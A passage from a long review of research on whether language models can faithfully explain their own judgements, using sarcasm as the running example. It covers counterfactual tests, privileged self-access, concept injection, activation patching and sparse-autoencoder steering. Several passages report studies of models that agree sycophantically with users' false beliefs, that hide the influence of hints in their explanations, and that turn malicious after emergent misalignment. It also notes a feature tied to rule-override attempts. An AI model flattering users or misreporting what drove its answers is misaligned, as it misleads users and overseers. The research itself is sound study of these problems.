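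Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method to cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. They also object that single changes can't reveal how concepts combine, which matters for sarcasm because explanations usually involve a clash between two things. Changing "late" to "early" and changing "best" to "worst" might each turn the verdict to "no", which would show that both parts matter. Only making both changes at once would distinguish a model that responds to any clash from one that responds only to praise after a misfortune. The first model might call "Thirty minutes early again. Worst airline ever." sarcastic.

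### A version for sarcasm

None of these studies tested verdicts on sarcasm. A similar study of sarcasm could vary the situation, the exaggeration, the punctuation and the target of the praise. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the late-flight post and explains that the passenger is mocking the airline with praise for a delay. The table compares the verdicts an observer should expect from this explanation with those of an imaginary model that answers "yes" whenever a post contains "best … ever".

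| What changes | Altered post | Verdict the explanation predicts | Verdict of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Thirty minutes early again. Best airline ever. | No | Yes |
| Exaggeration | Thirty minutes late again. Good airline. | Yes | No |
| Punctuation | Thirty minutes late again. Best airline ever!!! | Yes | Yes |
| Target | Thirty minutes late again. Best airport bookshop ever. | No | Yes |

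People would have to judge the altered posts as well, because an edit can change the meaning in ways the editor didn't intend. For example, some readers might take "Good airline" as a sincere remark by a patient customer.

Researchers could also keep the post and change the question, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does with other material. If a model's explanation is that the writer is feigning delight, an observer should expect the model to answer "no" when asked whether the writer would recommend the airline. This would help test explanations that describe an attitude but don't imply a particular edit to the post.

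The instructions to the model matter too. People who explain a joke usually mention only the main point, and a model that does the same may omit a minor influence that an observer needs to predict its other verdicts. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that an observer will use its reasoning to predict its answer to an altered question, and that it should leave out nothing important to that prediction. Comparing explanations written with and without this instruction would show how much of a low score comes from brevity.

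A sensible observer would probably make the same four predictions as in the table without reading any explanation. For the imaginary model, that observer would get one of the four right with or without the explanation, so the gain would be zero. If the model instead explained that it treats "best … ever" as sarcastic, the observer could get all four right, and the normalised gain would be 100%.

But the gain would also be zero for a model that judges by the delay and explains this truthfully, because the observer would have been right every time from the start. (The normalised gain would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.) Researchers would therefore have to report the observer's accuracy as well as the gain. They would also need posts for which common sense doesn't settle what the model will answer, such as mild praise after a minor inconvenience, because a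 truthful explanation can improve the observer's predictions on those posts.

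## Whether a model knows its own judgement better than an observer

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's other verdicts even if it draws on nothing inside the model. If a model correctly explains that it called the late-flight post sarcastic because of the delay, a second model that saw only the post and the "yes" would probably give the same reason. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations from other models helped observers nearly as much as self-explanations did.

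A model's explanation of its own verdict should differ from an observer's when the verdict has an unexpected cause, such as the phrase "best … ever". A second model that sees only the post and the verdict would still name the delay, the obvious reason. The first model could do better only if it had additional information about its own processing. An engineer needs explanations most in these cases, since anyone can guess the obvious reasons.

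### Testing for privileged access

Privileged access is a term from philosophy for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to rely on what you do or tell them. For a language model, the outside observer is another model with the same evidence.

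Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add a requirement for introspection. A model's way of learning about its internal states must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model may correctly report that its temperature is high, but it can infer this from the odd text it has just written, and so can any other reader. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

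Comsa and Shanahan propose a weaker definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They count a self-report as introspective if it depends on the model's internal activity at the time, even if an outside observer could do as well. An explanation that cites the delay might meet this standard if the hidden states behind the verdict also helped to produce the explanation. The stricter definition is more useful here because it requires a self-explanation to be more accurate than an observer's good guess.

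Researchers test for privileged access by comparing a model's reports about itself with another model's reports about it. Suppose model A is right about its own verdicts 80% of the time and model B is right about A's verdicts 70% of the time. B may be worse at this kind of task, so researchers also reverse the roles. If B is right about its own verdicts 75% of the time and A is right about B's only 65%, each model is more accurate about itself than the other model is, and a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

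Similarity could still explain why model A predicts its own verdicts better than another model does. Any model can predict A's verdict by judging whether the post is sarcastic and assuming that A agrees. This works better the more the model resembles A, so A has an advantage even if it has no special knowledge of its own judgement. A fair test therefore needs to compare A with a near-twin, such as a model with the same design and training data but different random starting values.

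This problem affects one of the best-known positive results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models trained on the same facts. They may have worked out the answer without writing it out, then described it, which would explain why they failed when the answers were long. They had no advantage over the other models in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would change their answers. That result is more worrying for sarcasm, because a model might predict its verdict on the early-flight post by judging the post, yet fail to detect that a user's opinion had swayed it.

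### What models report about grammar

Grammar allows a cleaner test than sarcasm because researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it anything. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence. If it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", it has learned something about subject-verb agreement. Researchers can then ask the model which sentence is better English and compare its answer with the probabilities.

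Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this comparison with three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models, all long superseded. They also tested word prediction and plausibility, for instance whether "The archer released the" should end in "arrow" or "interview". In English, the probabilities nearly always did as well as the models' answers or better. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less closely the answers followed the probabilities. In a small Chinese test, asking GPT-3.5 to compare two sentences scored about 80%, while comparing their probabilities scored about 60%. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

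A poor match between answers and probabilities doesn't settle whether a model has privileged access, because its answers might still match its own probabilities better than those of any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For two sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ that differ in grammaticality, they measured

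direct preference = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

stated preference = log *P*("1") − log *P*("2").

The second line uses the model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" when a prompt asks which sentence is better. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the sentences, in case a model favoured whichever came first. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they calculated the correlation between A's stated preferences and B's direct preferences. If models have privileged access, the correlation should be higher within a model than between it and a very similar model.

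The study used 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs, keeping only those on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because questions that every model answers alike can't be used to detect self-knowledge. The models were accurate by both methods, but agreement between the methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

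A model's stated preferences did not match its own probabilities significantly better than those of its near-twins or other members of its family. The match between one model's preferences and another's probabilities was better when the models were similar, but when the researchers controlled for similarity, the match within a single model was slightly worse than expected. They found the same pattern when they asked models to choose the next word in 4,000 items, from Wikipedia articles to random sequences of words, and when they looked only at the largest models.

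The closest comparison used only one model family, because only the OLMo models came in versions with different random starting values. With correlations this low, a small advantage for self-reports would also be hard to detect. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger proprietary models might behave differently. Still, their study is a strong reason not to assume that a model's fluent statements about language come from the knowledge it uses to produce language.

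Sarcasm judgements resemble grammar judgements in some ways. Researchers can test both with minimal pairs, and in both a model answers a question about a text that it also processes as ordinary language. Researchers could also measure sarcasm judgements directly by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations of the late-flight post, such as "Never flying with them again" and "Can't wait to fly with them again". If the first is much more probable, the model has in some sense taken the post as a complaint, though its stated verdict may differ.

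Judging grammar is very different from judging sarcasm, though. Whether "Every child have studied" is grammatical doesn't depend on who wrote it or what happened that day, as sarcasm can. The models in the grammar experiments also gave a preference, whereas a self-explanation gives a cause. A model could lack privileged access to its sentence probabilities and still be able to identify which part of a post influenced its verdict. The grammar results make this ability less likely but don't test for it.

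### Training a model to describe its own computations

The models in the grammar study were not trained to report on themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did train models to do this, and compared models that explained themselves with models that explained others. Each experiment left one *target* model unchanged and trained an *explainer* to answer questions about it. When a model "explained itself", the explainer was a further-trained copy of the target.

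The first kind of question was about features, which are directions in the target's hidden states. The researchers inserted a direction into the explainer's input as though it were a word and asked what it stood for. For example, a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. They took the correct answers from a public database of machine-written labels, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely the explainer's description matched each label. In a second check, another model used the description to predict where the feature would be active, and the researchers compared the predictions with the feature's real activity.

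The second kind was about interventions on hidden states. The target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers then replaced some of its hidden states with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

The third kind was about the input. The target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. The researchers checked the prediction by removing the hint and asking again.

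The table gives scores out of 100. For features, the target is Llama-3.1-8B and the other model is Qwen3-8B. For the other two kinds, the target is Qwen3-8B and the other model is Llama-3.1-8B, and a prediction counts only if it is completely correct.

| What the explainer reports | Target explains itself | Other model explains target | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
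| Effect of replacing hidden states | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

General ability doesn't explain these gaps. When the researchers reversed the roles for the last two kinds of question, Llama explained itself better than Qwen explained Llama, by 48.6 to 41.7 for hidden states and 63.8 to 56.7 for hints. Self-explanation also needed less data. With under 1% of the feature examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score for describing its own features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score.

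Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but similarity between the models explains the feature results at least as well. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same design and very similar training, scored 77.0 when it described Llama-3.1-8B's features, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. The advantage came from having hidden states like the target's. Under the near-twin test that Song, Mahowald and Hu used for grammar, these results would not count as evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

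The other two results also need careful interpretation. When the researchers withheld the replacement hidden state from Qwen, its score on its own interventions fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than Llama's score with the state supplied. Most of Qwen's success therefore came from the surrounding text and what it had learned in training, not from reading the hidden state in the question. In the hint experiment, a model could work out how it would answer without a hint. A copy of the target should be good at this even if it cannot inspect how the hint affected the original answer.

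A sarcasm version of the hint experiment would train a model to say whether its verdict on the late-flight post would change if "late" became "early". The model could answer correctly by judging the early-flight post. Its report would then be correct about what the verdict depends on, even though the model had made a second judgement instead of examining the first. That might be enough for an engineer, but it wouldn't show that the model could explain a verdict in its own terms, such as by reporting that it had represented the passenger as annoyed.

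The untrained scores matter more for everyday use, because people who ask a chatbot why it called a post sarcastic are usually asking a model without this training. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the answer changed in about two thirds of the test cases.

### Looking inward or learning the pattern

Training of this kind could teach a model to examine its own processing, or to imitate the method that produced the answers used in training. Li and colleagues have some evidence against plain imitation, because the explainer's description was sometimes right where the label was wrong. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label described computational processes. The explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts. On average, the explainer's descriptions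 were at least as accurate as the labels by the activity check.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used much simpler explanations, each consisting of one word. They worked with two Tulu-2 models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting news by topic, and deciding how two sentences relate. To find the most influential word, they blanked out each word *w* of a text *x* in turn and measured

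influence of *w* = *P*(answer | *x*) − *P*(answer | *x* without *w*).

If a model calls "I hate waking up early" negative with a probability of 0.95, and blanking out "hate" lowers this to 0.40, the influence of "hate" is 0.55. The researchers treated the word with the highest influence as the correct explanation, and trained the models to name it, blank it out, or replace it so that the answer would flip. An explanation passed the test if the edit it implied flipped the model's answer.

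On tweets, training raised the larger model's pass rate from 14% to 26% for naming a word and from 30% to 60% for replacing one. On the sentence-pair task, however, its pass rate for replacing a word fell from 24% to 19%. The pass rate for naming is also limited, because blanking even the most influential word flipped the answer in only about 30% of the training tweets. One-word explanations would suit sarcasm even less, since it usually depends on a combination of words.

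Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on. After learning to name influential words in tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news. Models that had learned to name words also got better at replacing them. Improvements in blanking and replacing words didn't transfer reliably to new tasks.

Doi and colleagues then looked at which words the trained model chose. It often named "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. They suggest this means it had learned more than a fixed trick. But an outside reader would also guess that "Iraq" matters to the topic of a news story and "hate" to the sentiment of a tweet. The model may have become better at guessing which words usually matter, and the experiment can't separate this from self-knowledge without an outside model trained on the same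 explanations.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to mention an influence on their answers only when it was real. Some of the questions are about people's motives, which makes them closer to pragmatic judgement. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to give the reason. Inserting "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the word if it changes the answer and omit it otherwise.

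The researchers scored this by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose an inserted word changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases. If the explanations mention it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, the correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

A model that always mentioned the word would gain nothing from doing so.

One kind of training taught the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the inserted word had changed its decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Yet when the same models wrote ordinary explanations, they often failed to mention the word or denied that it had mattered, so a model can learn to detect an influence when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its explanations. A second kind of training rewarded the model for mentioning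 a word in its explanations exactly when the word was influential. This raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

Training on one kind of influence transferred only weakly to the other. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 when it had to disclose the effect of hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred in the other direction. If training had taught a general ability to examine decisions, it should have helped with both kinds of influence. The models seem instead to have learned separately, for each kind, which insertions tend to matter.

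Cheah and colleagues also point out that they labelled which words were influential before training and didn't update the labels as the model changed. Some of the gain may have come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels, rather than from better explanations. The reward also made the explanations shorter, which lowers the risk of falsely citing a word as influential but gives readers less information.

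Neither Doi and colleagues nor Cheah and colleagues compared self-explanations with those of an outside model trained on the same labels, so their results can't establish privileged access. They do suggest that researchers could improve explanations of sarcasm verdicts by collecting minimal pairs, recording which changes reverse a model's verdict, and rewarding explanations that mention those changes. If the trained model then cited "best … ever" whenever the phrase had decided a verdict, its explanation would be faithful on that point even if it had only learned the pattern. To distinguish this from privileged access, researchers could test verdicts decided by a cue that was absent from training, such as a hashtag. A model that had only learned the pattern would probably not mention it.

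### Noticing a planted concept

Researchers can rule out guessing from the text by putting something into a model's hidden states that the text doesn't mention. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). To plant the concept "bread", for example, researchers steer the model with a vector for that concept while it processes an unrelated prompt. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Models sometimes report one and name it correctly. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access, because someone who sees only the prompt couldn't know about the planted concept.

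However, a correct report doesn't prove that the model noticed the planted concept. Steering a model strongly towards "bread" could make it write that word even if it had noticed nothing, and steering can also make it more likely to answer "yes". Researchers therefore also ask the question when they haven't planted anything. When Macar and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, the chat model in one setting reported a planted concept in 10.8% of trials and never reported one that wasn't there. It both detected and correctly named the concept in 4.6%. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, claimed to detect something about 40% of the time whether or not the researchers had planted a concept.

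Macar and colleagues then traced part of the mechanism. Some features in the later layers push the model towards answering "no" by default. A planted concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. The model had also learned to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a direction in the hidden states associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%. A model can therefore detect more than it reports.

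A model's ability to detect a disturbance does not show that it can explain a judgement. When a model reads the airline post normally, nothing has been planted, and the representation of the delay is what one would expect after the word "late", so a mechanism that responds to anomalies might have nothing to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence of a link between the two abilities. In models trained to report simple internal signals, some of the components that reported planted signals also helped to report signals from ordinary processing. But the overlap was moderate, and the study makes no claim about whether models have privileged access without such training.

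The same method could test explanations of sarcasm judgements. Researchers could plant a representation of annoyance while a model reads the early-flight post, and keep the cases in which its verdict changes from "no" to "yes". They would then ask the model for its reason, and ask a second model to explain the same verdict from the text alone. The second model would have to find a reason in the post, perhaps that arriving early means a long wait. If the first model gave that reason too, it would be guessing from the text as the second model did. If it reported an impression of annoyance that nothing in the post supported, and did so more often than when the researchers planted an unrelated concept, it would be describing a cause that the second model had no access to.

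## Tracing causes inside the model over many sentences

To check a model's explanation of its verdict, researchers need a separate way to find out what caused the verdict. The usual way is *activation patching*, in which they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure how the answer changes.

### Copying one internal value

For the airline posts, researchers need to run the model three times: on the late-flight post, on the early-flight post, and on the early-flight post again with one internal value copied in from the first run.

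In each run, they record the log-odds, which here means the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a share of the gap between the two normal runs:

effect = (patched − sincere) / (sarcastic − sincere).

Suppose the log-odds are +3 for the late-flight post, −1 for the early-flight post and +2 for the patched run. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75, so copying that one value closed three quarters of the gap between the two posts. An effect of 0 means copying the value made no difference.

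Zhang and Nanda prefer log-odds to probabilities, partly because probabilities can hide components that make an answer less likely. If copying a value lowers the log-odds of "yes" from −5 to −6, the probability falls only from about 0.7% to 0.2%, which is easy to miss.

Copying the whole hidden state at one position shows roughly where the information travels. The effect has to be 1 at the changed word before the first layer, because nothing else differs between the two posts, and also at the last position after the final layer. The layers in between are more informative because they can show, for example, whether information about the delay reaches the answer through the words "Best airline ever" or bypasses them.

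Some researchers add random noise to a word instead of replacing it. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using GPT-2 XL, an older model. The most important layers looked two to five times as important with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend replacing the word with a similar one. For example, "early" can replace "late" if both words have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.

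### The cost on larger models

To find which components matter, researchers have to repeat the third run for every component and every pair of posts. The components are often *attention heads*, the parallel parts of a layer's attention.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) shows how quickly the amount of computation grows. The paper tests whether the heads involved in sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, are also involved when the model judges if a statement is true. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and Pandey used 150 pairs of prompts, so patching each head separately takes 153,600 runs per task. The same test on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, would take 768,000 runs, and each run would need about nine times as much computation.

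Pandey patched single attention heads in three models with up to eight billion parameters, but found this infeasible for models with 32 billion or more parameters on the available hardware, one or two large graphics processors. The paper gives the compute time as more than 50 processor-hours per model in one place and more than 100 in another.

For the larger models, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between the two kinds of prompt, then patched the top-ranked heads as a group. This takes much less compute than the full test but only roughly matches it. In the three small models, the correlation between this ranking and the patching results ranged from 0.41 to 0.61.

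The group results also show that a component can matter without being essential. In Llama-3.1-70B, copying the selected heads restored about 13% of the gap, compared with less than 1% for random heads. But replacing their output with its average value changed the sycophancy rate no more than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to other pathways in large models that can do the same work. In the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, switching off 13 heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left accuracy on factual statements almost unchanged.

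Researchers who find that sarcasm and another task share attention heads should compare that overlap with the overlap between unrelated tasks. In Pandey's study, even unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment shared four to seven times as many important heads as chance would predict. An overlap of that size between sarcasm and theory of mind would therefore be little evidence of a specific link between them.

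### Estimating all the effects at once

*Attribution patching* replaces the many patched runs with an estimate. The researchers run the model on both posts and then compute the gradient of the log-odds in the early-flight run. The gradient gives the rate at which the log-odds would change if each internal value changed slightly. For a component with the value *a*, the estimate is

change in log-odds ≈ (*a* in the sarcastic run − *a* in the sincere run) × gradient at *a*.

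If *a* is 4 in the sarcastic run and 0 in the sincere run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is 2 points. If the gap between the two normal runs is 4 points, the effect is 2/4, or 0.5. When a component's output is a list of numbers, the estimate is the sum of the products. The method needs two normal runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, however many components the model has.

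The estimate assumes that the log-odds change at a constant rate from one value to the other. Suppose a component has no influence until *a* passes 1, and then adds one point to the log-odds for each further unit. Raising *a* from 0 to 4 adds 3 points, which is an effect of 0.75. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Attention causes a similar problem. If a head already draws almost entirely on one word, a small change hardly affects it, although a large change could redirect it to another word.

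Researchers can catch false positives by actually patching the highest-scoring components. They also need to patch a sample of low-scoring ones to find out how much the estimate misses. They can improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values.

### Separating a hidden state into features

A head or a hidden state that affects the verdict may carry information about the delay, the praise and the topic all at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to break a hidden state down into features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it with two equations. An encoder turns the hidden state *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and a decoder uses *z* to build an approximation *x̂* of the original:

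*z* = σ(*x* *W*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *z* *W*_d + *b*_d.

The *W*s and *b*s are numbers learned in training, and σ sets weak activations to zero. Each row of *W*_d is the direction in the hidden state that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using many features. With λ = 0.01, an approximation with a squared error of 0.5 and 40 active features has a loss of 0.9. One with an error of 0.2 and 100 active features has a loss of 1.2, so training favours the first, which is less accurate but uses fewer features. A typical autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B represents a hidden state of 4,096 numbers using about 131,000 features, 64 of which are active at a time.

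Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so it might find a feature useful for studying sarcasm, such as one for "best … ever", that they hadn't thought to look for. They could then patch that feature alone from one post into another.

### Linking features into a graph

Researchers found how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by using an attribution graph, a causal diagram that links features of this kind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained networks similar to sparse autoencoders to imitate parts of the model's layers, with each part's output expressed as a sum of contributions from features. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weakest links.

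A graph for the late-flight post might show a feature for delays activating a feature for unwelcome events. That feature and one for strong praise would then together raise the score for "yes". If the model explained that the passenger is mocking the airline for the delay, this graph would support its explanation. A graph in which "best … ever" led directly to "yes" would count against it.

These graphs leave a lot unexplained. When the Anthropic researchers ran a model with the imitation networks in place of the original parts, its most likely next word matched the original model's only about half the time. To account for the difference, the graphs include the missing part of each output as an "error" node, which affects the answer but has no interpretation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter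 of the prompts they tried.

The method also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. A graph can therefore show that information about the delay reached "Best airline ever", but not why the attention heads connected the two, which may be the most important step in judging sarcasm.

Each graph describes a single prompt, so researchers must combine many graphs to learn how a model usually judges sarcasm. They can count how often the same link appears, or they can match positions by role (such as the changed word, the praise and the final token) and average the effects. They should also report how much the effects vary, because an average of 0.4 could come from 0.4 on every pair, or from 0.8 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the model has more than one way of judging sarcasm.

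With results from many posts, researchers could also test the model's explanations. They could sort the posts by the reason the model gave and compare how much the features affected its judgment. If the explanations are faithful, features for unwelcome events should have a larger effect in posts where the model cited the misfortune than in posts where it cited the exaggeration.

### Sarcasm features in GPT-4o

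OpenAI researchers found features related to sarcasm while studying *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find its cause in GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on hidden states from the model's middle layer (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

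They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that most increased malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

Three of the ten features are related to sarcasm. OpenAI interpreted feature 31 as sarcasm and satire, feature 55 as sarcasm in fiction, and feature 89 as sarcastic advice. (The numbers are their ranks by increase in activation.) Like the other seven, these features increased malicious answers when added to the original model and reduced such answers when subtracted from the misaligned versions. Feature 10, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", had the strongest effect.

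Sarcasm plausibly appears here because a person who recommends something obviously harmful is often joking. Training on bad advice may strengthen whatever GPT-4o learned from sarcastic advice on the web. But Wang and colleagues measured how malicious the answers were, not whether steering changed GPT-4o's judgement of someone else's post. A feature that makes a model write like a sarcastic person may not affect whether the model thinks an airline customer is being sarcastic. Researchers with access to GPT-4o could test this by adding feature 31 while the model judges the early-flight post.

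In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Harmful training again increased the activation of features that respond to a mocking tone. However, the researchers prioritized features with such descriptions when they chose about 30 candidates per model for steering, which weakens the confirmation.

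Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment, and how much a feature had increased didn't predict how well it steered the model. Still, in three of the models, the selected features produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for 50 features picked at random from those that had changed most. Most of the successful features concerned power and control. The strongest, which raised misaligned answers to 62% in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules.

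### Simple methods that do better

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the most influential criticism of sparse autoencoders, compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect performance. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

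One of the simple methods, *difference in means*, takes the average hidden state for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

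Prompting was by far the best way to steer, but it reveals nothing about how the model works inside. The comparison with difference in means matters more here because that method also produces a direction in the hidden states. Difference in means did better on both tests with much less compute, but it needs labelled examples of a concept the researcher has already thought of.

Much of the detection problem came from picking the wrong feature. Wu and colleagues had matched features to concepts using automatic descriptions, which they acknowledge tend to focus on individual words and miss abstract ideas. When they picked features using labelled examples instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, so a feature that reliably detects a concept may have little influence on what the model writes.

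In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain this by distinguishing *input features*, which respond to particular words in the text, from *output features*, which make particular words more likely in the answer. Few features do both. Arad and colleagues gave each feature an output score based on how much it promoted its associated words after a neutral prompt, and discarded those with low scores. The table gives steering scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a common way to train a model further by adjusting a small number of added weights.

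| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Sparse autoencoder in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench. But their own scores were already higher than AxBench's before they discarded any features, and discarding features raised those scores about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Each concept in AxBench comes from one feature, so discarding features also seems to remove the harder concepts from the average, while the other methods were scored on all of them.

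The features that steer the model best may also be the least useful for explaining its sarcasm verdicts. High output scores mostly occur in the later layers, where a feature may do little more than make the word "sarcastic" or "yes" more likely. A feature that represents the passenger's annoyance would more plausibly be in the middle layers, where both kinds of score tend to be low.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose features another way, by matching them to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also adjusted the steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. The tags name topics, such as baseball, so this result may not carry over to a tone like sarcasm. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the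 model and see its main value in research.

### Features that don't match their descriptions

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined features in Llama 3.1 8B one at a time. The basic method worked. One coffee feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and adding it turned a passage about favourite cocktails into one about coffee. A feature for sadness and regret made the model continue cheerful openings in a melancholy way.

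Other features were less reliable. One described as "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", because both words contain the token "coff". Another, supposedly about wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own. A feature described as about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. When Ronge and colleagues steered the model towards tennis with a strength of 1, its answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a strength of 2.

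They also found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their descriptions across the model's 32 layers. Three of these had identical descriptions but behaved differently. If sarcasm is spread over a similar number of features, patching one of them could have almost no effect on the verdict, even if together they determine it.

Ronge and colleagues chose examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't tell from their report how common these problems are. But the examples show that describing a feature as "sarcastic tone" is only a hypothesis. The feature might actually respond to the words "Oh great", and researchers would need to test it on sincere posts containing the same words to find out.

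Later work offers partial remedies. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and that adding closely related features can help. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that layer depth makes a large difference. In a nine-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 didn't respond at any strength the researchers tried, compared with 46% at layer 36.

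### Shared tools for open models

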